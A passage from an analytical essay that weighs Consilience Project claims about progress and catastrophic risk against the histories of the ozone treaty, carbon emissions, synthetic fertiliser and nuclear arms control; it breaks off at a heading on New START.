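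The Montreal Protocol used all three. Members stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed out. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to those countries and buying refrigerators and other products containing CFCs from them. Barrett argues that other countries believed the threat because members would benefit from carrying it out, since factories could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. The treaty also came into force only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, which protected early members from bearing the costs alone.

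China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. In 1990 richer countries created a fund to pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member had ratified it by 2009. Substitutes also cost less than industry had warned. Some electronics companies that had used CFCs to clean circuit boards found that they could use water or skip the cleaning.

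### Whether the repair has lasted

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

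The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, but NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, ranked the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusually strong winds around Antarctica had kept the air there cold, which speeds up the destruction of ozone. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles. NOAA estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

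Some countries and companies have broken or exploited the rules. In 2018 scientists noticed that CFC-11, one of the banned CFCs, was disappearing from the atmosphere too slowly. They traced much of the new pollution to eastern China. The government there then cracked down, and emissions fell. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the illegal production had done little damage by then, though in one scenario it would delay the ozone hole's recovery by about two years.

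A legal exemption may do more harm. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these leaks are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

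The treaty also created a new problem, which seems to fit Schmachtenberger's prediction that solving one problem will produce another. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which don't harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. However, the change did not make warming worse overall, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. In 2016 the same countries used the treaty to begin cutting HFCs.

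At their meeting in November 2026, they agreed on a further $695 million for poorer countries over three years, though almost half of it was left over from earlier. They could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The repair has lasted nearly forty years but still depends on people checking for violations.

### Carbon dioxide

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that countries will emit 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a margin of error from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise, so emissions may not fall at all. Much of the projected fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. Total emissions, including those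 from deforestation and other changes in land use, are projected to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

In the model of 100 countries, suppose again that c is 3.5, with no payments or trade restrictions. If every country cut its emissions, each would be 96.5 better off. But any country can save 3.5 by not cutting, and loses only 1. Barrett showed in 1994 that a few countries can still sustain a treaty under these conditions. Four could agree to cut only as long as all four do, and each would gain 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop too, because cutting would then cost them more than they got back. A fifth member would do better to leave, since the other four would keep cutting without it. The treaty therefore stays at four countries, and the 96 outside it each get a benefit of 4 without cutting.

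The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 ran into this problem. It limited emissions from industrial countries but not from China or India, and had no trade restrictions. In 2007 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared it with the Montreal Protocol and pointed out that economic models of the time suggested Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it benefits of only $12 billion. Later estimates of the damage from warming are much higher, but the United States never ratified Kyoto. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left that agreement for the second time in January 2026.

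Montreal's methods are difficult to copy for carbon dioxide. Refusing to buy CFC refrigerators affected a small part of trade, but almost every product takes energy to make, so a similar boycott would badly hurt the countries that imposed it. Payments to poorer countries would also have to be far larger. Rich countries promised in 2024 to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for poorer countries' climate plans, which is more than a thousand times the ozone fund's current annual budget.

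A carbon tariff is the nearest equivalent, and Rutt proposed one in his debate with Schmachtenberger. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus simulated a "climate club" whose members charge a tariff on all goods from outsiders. Small tariffs held the club together when members priced carbon dioxide at $25 a ton, but even a 10% tariff was too low at $100 a ton. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel, cement and a few other products. The scheme will test Schmachtenberger's prediction that other countries would keep buying the untaxed goods.

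Falling costs have so far achieved more than tariffs. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new solar farms became about 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2024, and that the cost of large batteries fell by 93%. Germany and a few other countries started the fall in solar costs by paying far more than the market price for solar power in the 2000s, which gave manufacturers, increasingly in China, a reason to expand and improve. When c falls below 1 in the model, a country gains by cutting emissions even if no other country does. Competition then helps cut emissions, because a power company that keeps burning more expensive coal loses customers to one that doesn't.

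This has slowed the growth of emissions but not yet reversed it. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and half of the emissions they avoid are in China. But the Global Carbon Project does not think these technologies are growing fast enough to bring a lasting fall in emissions. India's fossil emissions are set to rise by 4.4% in 2026, and the world's emissions from coal by 0.6%. Cheap solar panels also do little to cut emissions from cement, long flights or coal plants that their owners have already paid for. At the current rate, the world will within four years have emitted enough carbon dioxide to warm it by 1.5°C.

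### What made the difference

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | a few chemical companies | a few chemical companies | nearly everyone who burns fuel |
| Where the harm falls | mostly near the road | worldwide | worldwide |
| How visible the harm was | hidden in small losses of health and intelligence | a hole that satellites could map | gradual, and mixed with ordinary weather |
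| Substitutes | known from the start | ready within years once rules were coming | now cheap for electricity and cars, but not for everything |
| Rules | national bans | a treaty with penalties and payments | national targets without penalties |

DuPont and GM both changed their behaviour when laws or markets changed what was profitable, which supports a structural explanation over one based on the companies' character. DuPont made both the lead additive and CFCs. It denied that CFCs did harm when a ban threatened its sales, then supported limits when it expected to sell the replacements. GM helped introduce leaded petrol and later helped end it. Individual choices still mattered. Midgley and Kettering knew of workable alternatives, and Patterson risked his career when other scientists kept quiet.

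The number of producers can't be the whole explanation either, since leaded petrol and CFCs both came from a few companies. It seems to have mattered more whether independent scientists could measure the harm and whether a substitute was cheap enough. Kehoe's laboratory dominated lead research for decades, whereas no company controlled the ozone measurements in Antarctica. Good measurements aren't enough, though, since scientists have warned about carbon dioxide for longer than they have about CFCs.

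The Consilience Project says that harms like those of leaded petrol "aren't outliers", and it may be right that companies often sell new products before anyone has checked their long-term effects. But this cause was present in all three cases, so it cannot explain why they turned out so differently. "The same system" produced leaded petrol, the ban on it and the Montreal Protocol.

Both bans also count against the claim that fixing one problem at a time will fail. Governments ended the sale of leaded petrol for cars and nearly all use of CFCs without first removing competition or the profit motive. Schmachtenberger could reply that these were the easy cases, and carbon dioxide does suggest that people fix problems with cheap solutions long before those with expensive ones. But that claim is narrower than his, and it implies that the cost of a solution matters a great deal. A few governments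 lowered the cost of solar power for everyone by subsidising it early.

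## Synthetic fertiliser and the dispute over progress

Governments could ban leaded petrol and CFCs because cheap substitutes existed. Synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, which helps to feed about half of humanity, has no comparable substitute yet. *Development in Progress*, the Consilience Project's long critique of progress, which Schmachtenberger co-wrote, uses fertiliser as its main case study because admirers of progress cite it so often.

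### Making fertiliser from air

Plants need nitrogen to build proteins. Air is 78% nitrogen, but its atoms come in tightly bound pairs that plants can't split. Farmers used to depend on manure, on peas and beans (whose roots house bacteria that can split the pairs), and later on nitrate shipped from Chile. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber and his colleague Robert Le Rossignol combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, which plants can use. Carl Bosch of the chemical company BASF had the process running on an industrial scale by 1913, according to the magazine Distillations. The reaction is:

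N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

Factories usually get the hydrogen by reacting natural gas with steam. They compress it with nitrogen to at least 150 times atmospheric pressure and pass the mixture over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500°C. High pressure favours ammonia because four molecules turn into two, which take up less room. Heat speeds up the reaction but also breaks ammonia apart, so only about 15% of the gas reacts on each pass. Factories cool the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, draw it off and send the remaining gas back over the catalyst. Most of the ammonia goes into urea and other fertilisers.

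Erisman and four colleagues (2008) estimated that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed 44% of the world's people in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) assumes 48% for every year after 2008, so the increase since then in its count of people fed comes entirely from population growth. It also cites a separate estimate of 3.8 billion people for 2019. All these figures are rough. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) explains that better seeds, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests in the same decades, and that rich countries use much of their harvest to produce meat and biofuel.

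Manure could not have filled the gap, because it mostly returns nitrogen that was already on the farm. Much of today's manure contains nitrogen that came from a factory. Beans add new nitrogen, but in western Europe in the late 1800s they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals.

*Reality Check* (2025), by the Civilization Research Institute, the organisation behind the Consilience Project, dismisses the idea that the world needs industrial farming as "to a significant degree, propaganda and apologism". As evidence, it claims that chestnut trees in the eastern United States once produced a hundred times as many calories as all the country's industrial agriculture does now. This can't be right, because there were about four billion trees, and to produce a hundred times the calories in today's US maize crop alone, each would have had to drop roughly 17 tonnes of nuts a year. Many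 farms could manage with less fertiliser, but removing it suddenly is dangerous. Sri Lanka's government banned fertiliser imports in 2021, and although it lifted most of the ban within months, rice production fell by about a third the following year.

### Where the nitrogen goes

Crops take up only part of the fertiliser that farmers spread, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Biogeochemical flows*. Rain washes some of the rest into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae. When the algae die, the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen in the water, and fish leave or suffocate. The Civilization Research Institute counts more than 500 of these "dead zones", compared with 10 in 1960, though scientists also look for them much harder now. Dead zones can recover. After the Soviet Union collapsed, farmers around the Black Sea could no longer afford much fertiliser, and a huge dead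 zone there largely disappeared within a few years.

Fertiliser also accounts for about 2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, a figure the Consilience Project takes from a 2022 study by Stefano Menegat and two colleagues. They attribute more than half of those emissions to fields, where microbes turn some of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, and most of the rest to factories. Ammonia and nitrogen oxides account for 15–30% of particulate air pollution, according to Mongabay's *Agricultural nitrogen pollution is global threat but circular solutions await* (2024).

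The process had a military purpose from the start. Chemists can turn ammonia into nitric acid, which is used to make TNT and other explosives. When the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in the First World War, synthetic ammonia kept the German army supplied with explosives. Erisman and his colleagues link the process to between 100 million and 150 million deaths in armed conflicts. Those people might still have died without it, since armies had other ways to obtain nitrate and to kill.

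Earth scientists have proposed "planetary boundaries", limits within which they think the planet would stay about as stable as it has been since farming began. For nitrogen, the limit is on how much of it people convert into reactive forms for farming. The Human Quest's *Nitrogen and Phosphorus Cycles*, which draws on PBScience's *Planetary Health Check 2025*, gives these figures in millions of tonnes a year:

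| | Nitrogen |
|---|---|
| Boundary | 62 |
| Start of the high-risk zone | 82 |
| Amount in 2025 | 165 |

In 2009 scientists had put the boundary at about 35 million tonnes, so its position depends heavily on how they judge the damage. Farming exceeds even the looser limit by a wide margin. The Consilience Project describes planetary boundaries as "point-of-no-return thresholds", but the scientists who drew them up set each one at a cautious distance from the danger. Much of the damage from nitrogen is also regional and reversible, as the Black Sea's recovery shows.

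### What the Consilience Project infers

The Consilience Project lists 33 side effects of the Haber-Bosch process, from dead zones and antibiotic overuse to weaker jaws and the move to cities. It accepts that the process largely freed people from famine and that almost two-fifths of humanity would not exist without it. It never weighs these benefits against the harms, and it admits that its causal links vary in strength. People were moving to cities long before industrial production began in 1913, for instance. In one item, it claims that resource use per person has grown more than a hundredfold because of population growth, but the endnote supports only a near-quadrupling of the population. Material use per person has roughly tripled since 1900.

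The *European Nitrogen Assessment* (2011) provides better evidence of serious harm. It estimated the damage from all nitrogen pollution in the European Union at €70 billion to €320 billion a year, more than twice what fertiliser was thought to add to farmers' incomes. Some of that pollution comes from car exhausts, and farmers' incomes don't include the benefit of cheaper food to consumers. Even so, European farmers were clearly imposing large costs on others.

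Defenders of fertiliser often argue that growing the same food without it would take far more land, and so destroy more forest. The Consilience Project replies in an endnote that this assumes the same population, which would have been smaller without fertiliser. That is a reasonable point about what might have happened after 1913, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do now, when more than eight billion people need to eat.

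The Consilience Project cites fertiliser and a series of harmful products, including asbestos, thalidomide and the pesticide DDT, and concludes that damaging side effects are "a pattern common to all technology". But it chose these products because they did harm. To find out how often technologies do more harm than their makers expect, someone would have to sample inventions without knowing how they turned out.

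The Consilience Project also proposes that a change should count as progress only if its externalities are systematically identified and internalised "as far as reasonably possible", which means that those who benefit prevent the harm or pay for it. It says inventors should first ask whether they could remove the cause of a problem instead of building something new. If they do build something, they should try "yellow teaming", which means asking what a plan would damage if it succeeded, rather than looking for ways to make it fail, as in red teaming. A yellow team might ask, for example, whether the plan would start an arms race or give one group power over others. The Project wants the law to require proof of safety before anyone uses a technology that might cause a global catastrophe.

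A yellow team in 1913 could easily have foreseen that ammonia would be used in explosives, since munitions were a central reason for making it, but could hardly have foreseen nitrous oxide's effect on the climate. Even with a century of hindsight, the Consilience Project left explosives off its own list, though it describes the list as incomplete.

The standard also depends on how people introduced a change rather than what came of it. Edward Jenner did no systematic study of side effects before he promoted smallpox vaccination in the 1790s, but the Consilience Project agrees that nobody wants smallpox back. People can also deal with externalities later, as Denmark did from the 1980s, when it restricted how much nitrogen farmers could spread and when, and roughly halved the nitrogen surplus without reducing harvests. The standard works better as advice to inventors than as a definition of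 progress.

### Health

The Consilience Project accuses champions of progress of cherry-picking, and names Pinker and the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling. Rosling's *Factfulness* (2018) uses global statistics to show that most people underestimate how much the world has improved. Pinker makes a similar case in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and both rely on the kind of data that Our World in Data collects.

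Average life expectancy worldwide rose from about 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2024. The Consilience Project accepts the increase but objects that much of it comes from fewer infant deaths. That is true, but saving infants' lives is an odd reason to discount the gain. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson, whose 2013 study it cites, estimated that nearly half of all children used to die before puberty. Now fewer than one in twenty do. People who survived early childhood also gained. In England and Wales, a five-year-old could expect to live to about 55 in 1841 and about 82 today.

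The Consilience Project also sees little evidence that people spend their extra years in good health. The World Health Organization (WHO) measures this with healthy life expectancy, which subtracts time lived with illness or disability according to how severe it is:

| | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 66.8 | 73.1 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 58.1 | 63.5 |
| Difference | 8.7 | 9.6 |

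Life expectancy rose by 6.3 years and healthy life expectancy by 5.4. The Consilience Project is therefore wrong about most of the added years, although people spend almost a year longer in poor health. Covid-19 then reduced both measures, but life expectancy has since recovered.

Some of the paper's other evidence comes only from the United States. It cites falling life expectancy there, which dropped from 78.9 years in 2014 to 76.4 in 2021 but reached a record 79.0 in 2024. It also uses American figures to support its claim that suicide is rising among children and teenagers, while the world's overall suicide rate fell by more than a third between 2000 and 2019. The Civilization Research Institute prints a chart of the growing number of people living with cancer, but that number rises when populations grow and age, and when patients survive longer. At any given age, people are about a quarter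 less likely to die of cancer than in 1990.

The Consilience Project's claims are better supported on obesity, which has increased almost everywhere, and on young people's mental health, which has worsened in several rich countries. The project also says a growing share of old people are lonely and depressed, but concedes in an endnote that studies over recent decades are inconsistent and show little change.

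### Poverty

In January 2019 Bill Gates shared a chart by Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, in which extreme poverty fell from 94% of humanity in 1820 to 10% in 2015. The anthropologist Jason Hickel attacked it in the Guardian. He argued that the figures before 1981 came from estimates of national income, which miss much of what people grew themselves or gathered from common land. He also thought the poverty line of $1.90 a day was far too low. At $7.40 a day, the number of poor people had risen since 1981.

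Roser and his colleague Joe Hasell answered that the historical estimates do try to include food people grew for themselves, and that the share of people in poverty had fallen whichever line one chose. The Consilience Project sides with Hickel, and says that a line of $6.85 a day shows almost no reduction in thirty years. World Bank figures show what each side is counting:

| | 1990 | 2024 or 2025 |
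|---|---|---|
| Under $3.00 a day (2021 prices) | 2.3 billion people, 43% | 0.8 billion people, 10% |
| Under $6.85 a day (2017 prices) | about 3.6 billion people, 69% | about 3.5 billion people, 44% |

The number of people below the higher poverty line has barely changed, as the Consilience Project says, but the world's population grew by almost three billion over the same period, and the share in poverty fell by more than a third. The number matters for judging how much hardship exists, but the share is a better guide to whether a person born today is likely to be poor, and it has fallen at both poverty lines.

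Hickel's doubts about the early figures were partly justified. In 2021 the economic historian Michail Moatsos priced the food, fuel and housing people needed in each period and estimated extreme poverty in 1820 at 76%, well below the 94% in Roser's chart. In 2023 Dylan Sullivan and Hickel went further, arguing from wages, heights and death rates since the 1500s that mass destitution spread with colonial conquest and the growth of capitalism, rather than being humanity's normal condition. If so, a chart that starts in 1820 starts near a low point for some regions, and part of the later gain is recovery. That would change who deserves credit for the improvement, but extreme poverty has still fallen since 1990.

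The improvement may not continue. Roser warned in 2025 that most people still in extreme poverty live in countries whose economies are hardly growing, and that on current trends the number of extremely poor people will start to rise after 2030.

### Education and violence

About 12% of adults could read in 1820, and about 87% can now. The Consilience Project accepts that more people have basic schooling but argues that they learn less. There is considerable evidence for this. Average PISA scores for 15-year-olds in rich countries fell by 15 points in maths and 10 in reading between 2018 and 2022, and 20 points is roughly a year's learning. The project also cites a 2022 study of 87 countries by Alexis Le Nestour, Laura Moscoviz and Justin Sandefur, which finds that in much of the developing world, people who finished five years of school are no more likely to be able to read than those who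 did so half a century ago, and in some places are less likely.

But the study doesn't support the Consilience Project's claim that literacy itself is falling. Literacy has risen even where schools have got worse, because so many more children now go to school.

On violence, the Consilience Project discusses only war, where the long-run trend is uncertain. Pinker's case is stronger on murder. The historian Manuel Eisner estimated that between 20 and 40 people in every 100,000 were murdered each year in late medieval Europe, compared with about one today. The Consilience Project's more important point is about weapons. It says that the total energy available for destruction is now trillions of times greater than ever before, but the endnote compares a single musket shot with the largest hydrogen bomb ever tested. That comparison doesn't measure the total, though it shows how much damage one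 weapon can now do.

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed whether life has improved over the long run. To avoid cherry-picking, he worked through all the long-run data he could find. He concluded that life had clearly improved for the average person over the last two centuries or so, but found no clear trend in the thousands of years of farming before that. He was less sure that violence had declined once he counted the largest wars and massacres. His review considered only human lives. The Consilience Project argues that progress has harmed other species almost without exception, and someone who gives much weight to the tens of billions of animals on factory farms could accept all of Karnofsky's data and still think the world has got worse.

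### A good record and a bad prospect

Averages show what has happened to people so far, but not how likely a catastrophe was or whether it is becoming more likely. If the risk of a global catastrophe is r each year, the chance of getting through a century without one is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 90% if r is 0.1%, and 37% if r is 1%.

Life expectancy, income and literacy could rise equally fast at the lower and the higher risk until the year of the catastrophe. Even a century without a catastrophe would be weak evidence about which risk people had faced. The chance of such a century is 90% at the lower risk and 37% at the higher one, so someone who had thought the two risks equally probable should still give the higher one a probability of about 29%. If the catastrophe would have killed everyone, a safe century is even weaker evidence, because nobody would have survived to observe the alternative.

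The risk might also grow. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every 25 years. People would then have a 90% chance of getting through the first 50 years, but only a 65% chance of getting through the next 50. Surviving the first 50 years would therefore be a poor guide to their chances in the next 50.

The same invention can bring both benefit and harm. Haber's chemistry fed billions of people and also supplied the explosives for two world wars. Forethought's paper on advancing progress views the record of progress favourably, but argues that faster progress would be good only if it didn't also bring forward the end of humanity.

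Pinker and Rosling's data therefore can't refute Schmachtenberger's warning, but the side effects of fertiliser don't establish it either. The Consilience Project claims that on the current path such effects "will end civilization's story". Yet dead zones and obesity develop over decades, and people can measure and sometimes reverse them. They are weak evidence of how likely a sudden disaster is that leaves no time for repair. Estimating that likelihood requires other evidence, such as how often people have come close to catastrophe, how many people could cause one, and whether safeguards worked when someone made a mistake.

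## Nuclear weapons since 1945

People have lived for eighty years with nuclear weapons, which could cause a disaster that leaves no time for repair. The United States and the Soviet Union each built enough to destroy the other several times over, and each said it was only defending itself. But they also signed treaties and scrapped most of what they had built, and so far they have not fought a nuclear war.

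### The security dilemma

A state that arms only for protection can still frighten its neighbours, because they can't be sure what it will do with the weapons. They arm in response, and the first state feels less safe and buys more. The political scientist John Herz named this the "security dilemma" in 1950. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed by late 1961 that it had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

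Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a side that fires all 100 destroys about 80 enemy missiles and has none left, while the other side still has about 20. If each missile instead carries ten warheads, as some did from the 1970s, the attacker can send two warheads to each silo by firing only 20 missiles. That destroys about 96 enemy missiles and leaves the attacker with 80. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire before the other, even if neither wants a war.

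The victim's last four missiles still carry 40 warheads, enough to deter most leaders. But if the attacker has a shield that can stop 40 warheads, it might be able to strike first and avoid retaliation. A shield that protects only its owner's cities therefore looks like a threat to the other side, and the obvious response is to build more missiles. The two governments understood this, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited such shields. The United States left it in 2002, saying it needed defences against states such as North Korea. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to get past those defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

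All this assumes that governments mainly want to be safe. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that a state can survive under many policies, but that staying a great power is hard. States that do so behave as if they wanted influence more than security. If so, great powers are a product of selection, like the conquerors in Schmookler's parable, and reassuring them would not stop them arming.

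Rivalries inside a government can also lead it to build more weapons. In 1949 American admirals told Congress that the air force's plan for atomic bombing was immoral and would not win a war. They proposed atomic strikes by navy aircraft instead.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up on certain conditions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the offer came about and why it failed. The physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advice from J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The authority would spread its plants among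 several countries so that no country would have a large head start if the arrangement collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch toughened the plan by adding swift punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto, and by having international surveyors examine Soviet uranium resources before the Americans gave up anything comparable. Five days after he presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that disarmament come first. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would remain, and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed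 because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Any negotiators would have faced several obstacles. The countries could not disarm and open their facilities all at once, and every possible sequence favoured one of them. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, compared Baruch's sequence to a card game in which the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards, its research and its uranium, before the Americans decided whether to go on playing. Inspectors with enough access to rule out a secret bomb programme would also learn which sites to attack, and Stalin feared foreign inspectors in any case. Quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran had left neither side willing to take the other's word.

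Individuals also made agreement harder. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's. He also made abolishing the veto his main demand, although the veto mattered little, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war against it whatever the Security Council decided. Truman, who soon regretted appointing Baruch, had avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb when they met in 1945. Many American officials were in no hurry to agree because they expected their monopoly to last for years.

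In August 1945, Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from late 1946 in which he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but doubts that he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) agrees that Truman and Baruch would not have compromised.

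Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, and doubt that clearer thinking or better diplomacy would have prevented it. They suggest it might have been avoided if, for example, Stalin had died in 1945 or leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

Other countries' choices suggest that Stalin's position only partly explains his decision. Britain and France were American allies with no reason to fear an American attack, but both built nuclear weapons. Canada had taken part in the wartime project and could have built them too, but chose not to. The pressure to build them was therefore strong on states that wanted to be great powers, but others could resist it.

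### Why a common threat does not unite rivals

The late political scientist Nathan Sears studied why governments so often fail to unite against threats to everyone. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026), who served on his doctoral committee, explains that Sears used the term "survival interdependence" to mean that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not its leaders recognise this.

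The forum post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes the abstract of his 2022 dissertation. Politicians "securitise" an issue when they persuade people that it threatens their survival and justifies extraordinary action. Sears studied "macrosecuritisation", in which they do this on behalf of all humanity. He compared the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He explained the outcomes by three conditions:

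- how stable the balance of power was;
- how much influence domestic groups had, and what they wanted;
- what leaders believed about the threat.

Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, because no world authority can act for humanity. If the three conditions lead these powers to think mainly of national security, they fear each other more than the common threat.

The Baruch Plan fits the theory well, but a theory with three conditions and only three cases is easy to fit. One of the conditions is leaders' beliefs, so the theory isn't purely structural either. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) complain in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that explanations for such failures have generally been ad hoc.

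Great powers have sometimes agreed about a threat. Belfield (2023) reports in *Nathan Sears* that Sears counted nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter among the cases where they had recognised the threat, and climate change and the abolition of nuclear weapons among the cases where they had not. Belfield questions whether the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He thinks the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a better example of cooperation.

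Extraordinary action can also be dangerous. Before 1949 several American generals and journalists wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, favoured threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. Americans were tired of war, but Zaidi and Dafoe think overconfidence may also have prevented an attack, because officials who believed the Soviet bomb was years away saw less need to attack.

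### Two officers

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The American crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow and was extremely hot inside. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped calm the captain, and the submarine surfaced. Other veterans have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

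On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

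Petrov thought that his colleagues, who had only military training, might have reported an attack. This supports the view that nothing happened that night because of who was on duty, but it does not show that individuals matter more than structure. The rivalry, the short flight time of missiles and the decision to put nuclear torpedoes on submarines explain why so much depended on individual officers.

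Suppose each such incident has a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through ten of them is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Better training might reduce the 5%, but governments can also reduce the number of incidents. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link for this purpose, even though they remained rivals.

### What restraint has achieved

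In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Sweden, Brazil, South Korea and others gave up programmes or serious plans, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and they accept international inspections. The United States also promised to protect its allies, and threatened to withdraw support from South Korea and Taiwan if they continued their weapons programmes. These rewards and penalties resemble those that sustained the Montreal Protocol, except that the countries with the most nuclear weapons kept theirs.

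American and Swedish researchers estimate that the number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,200 at the start of 2025. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They also agreed to let each other's inspectors watch, though inspection had seemed impossible in 1946. In 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later.

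Those two years are hard to explain if great powers always seek more influence. Gorbachev inherited much the same rivalry as his predecessors but chose differently. He also inherited a failing economy, so structural pressures may have helped change his mind.

The history of nuclear test bans resembles that of leaded petrol. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive fallout that turned up in children's teeth, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. Each could protect its own citizens without trusting its rivals very far, because a test in the open air is hard to hide. But all three countries went on developing weapons. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Although it has never come into force, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested nuclear weapons between then and the end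 of 2025. North Korea's last known test was in 2017.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation can explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, but it cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had none. Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo developed against using them. Practical worries about escalation and the reaction of allies probably also contributed.

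### After New START

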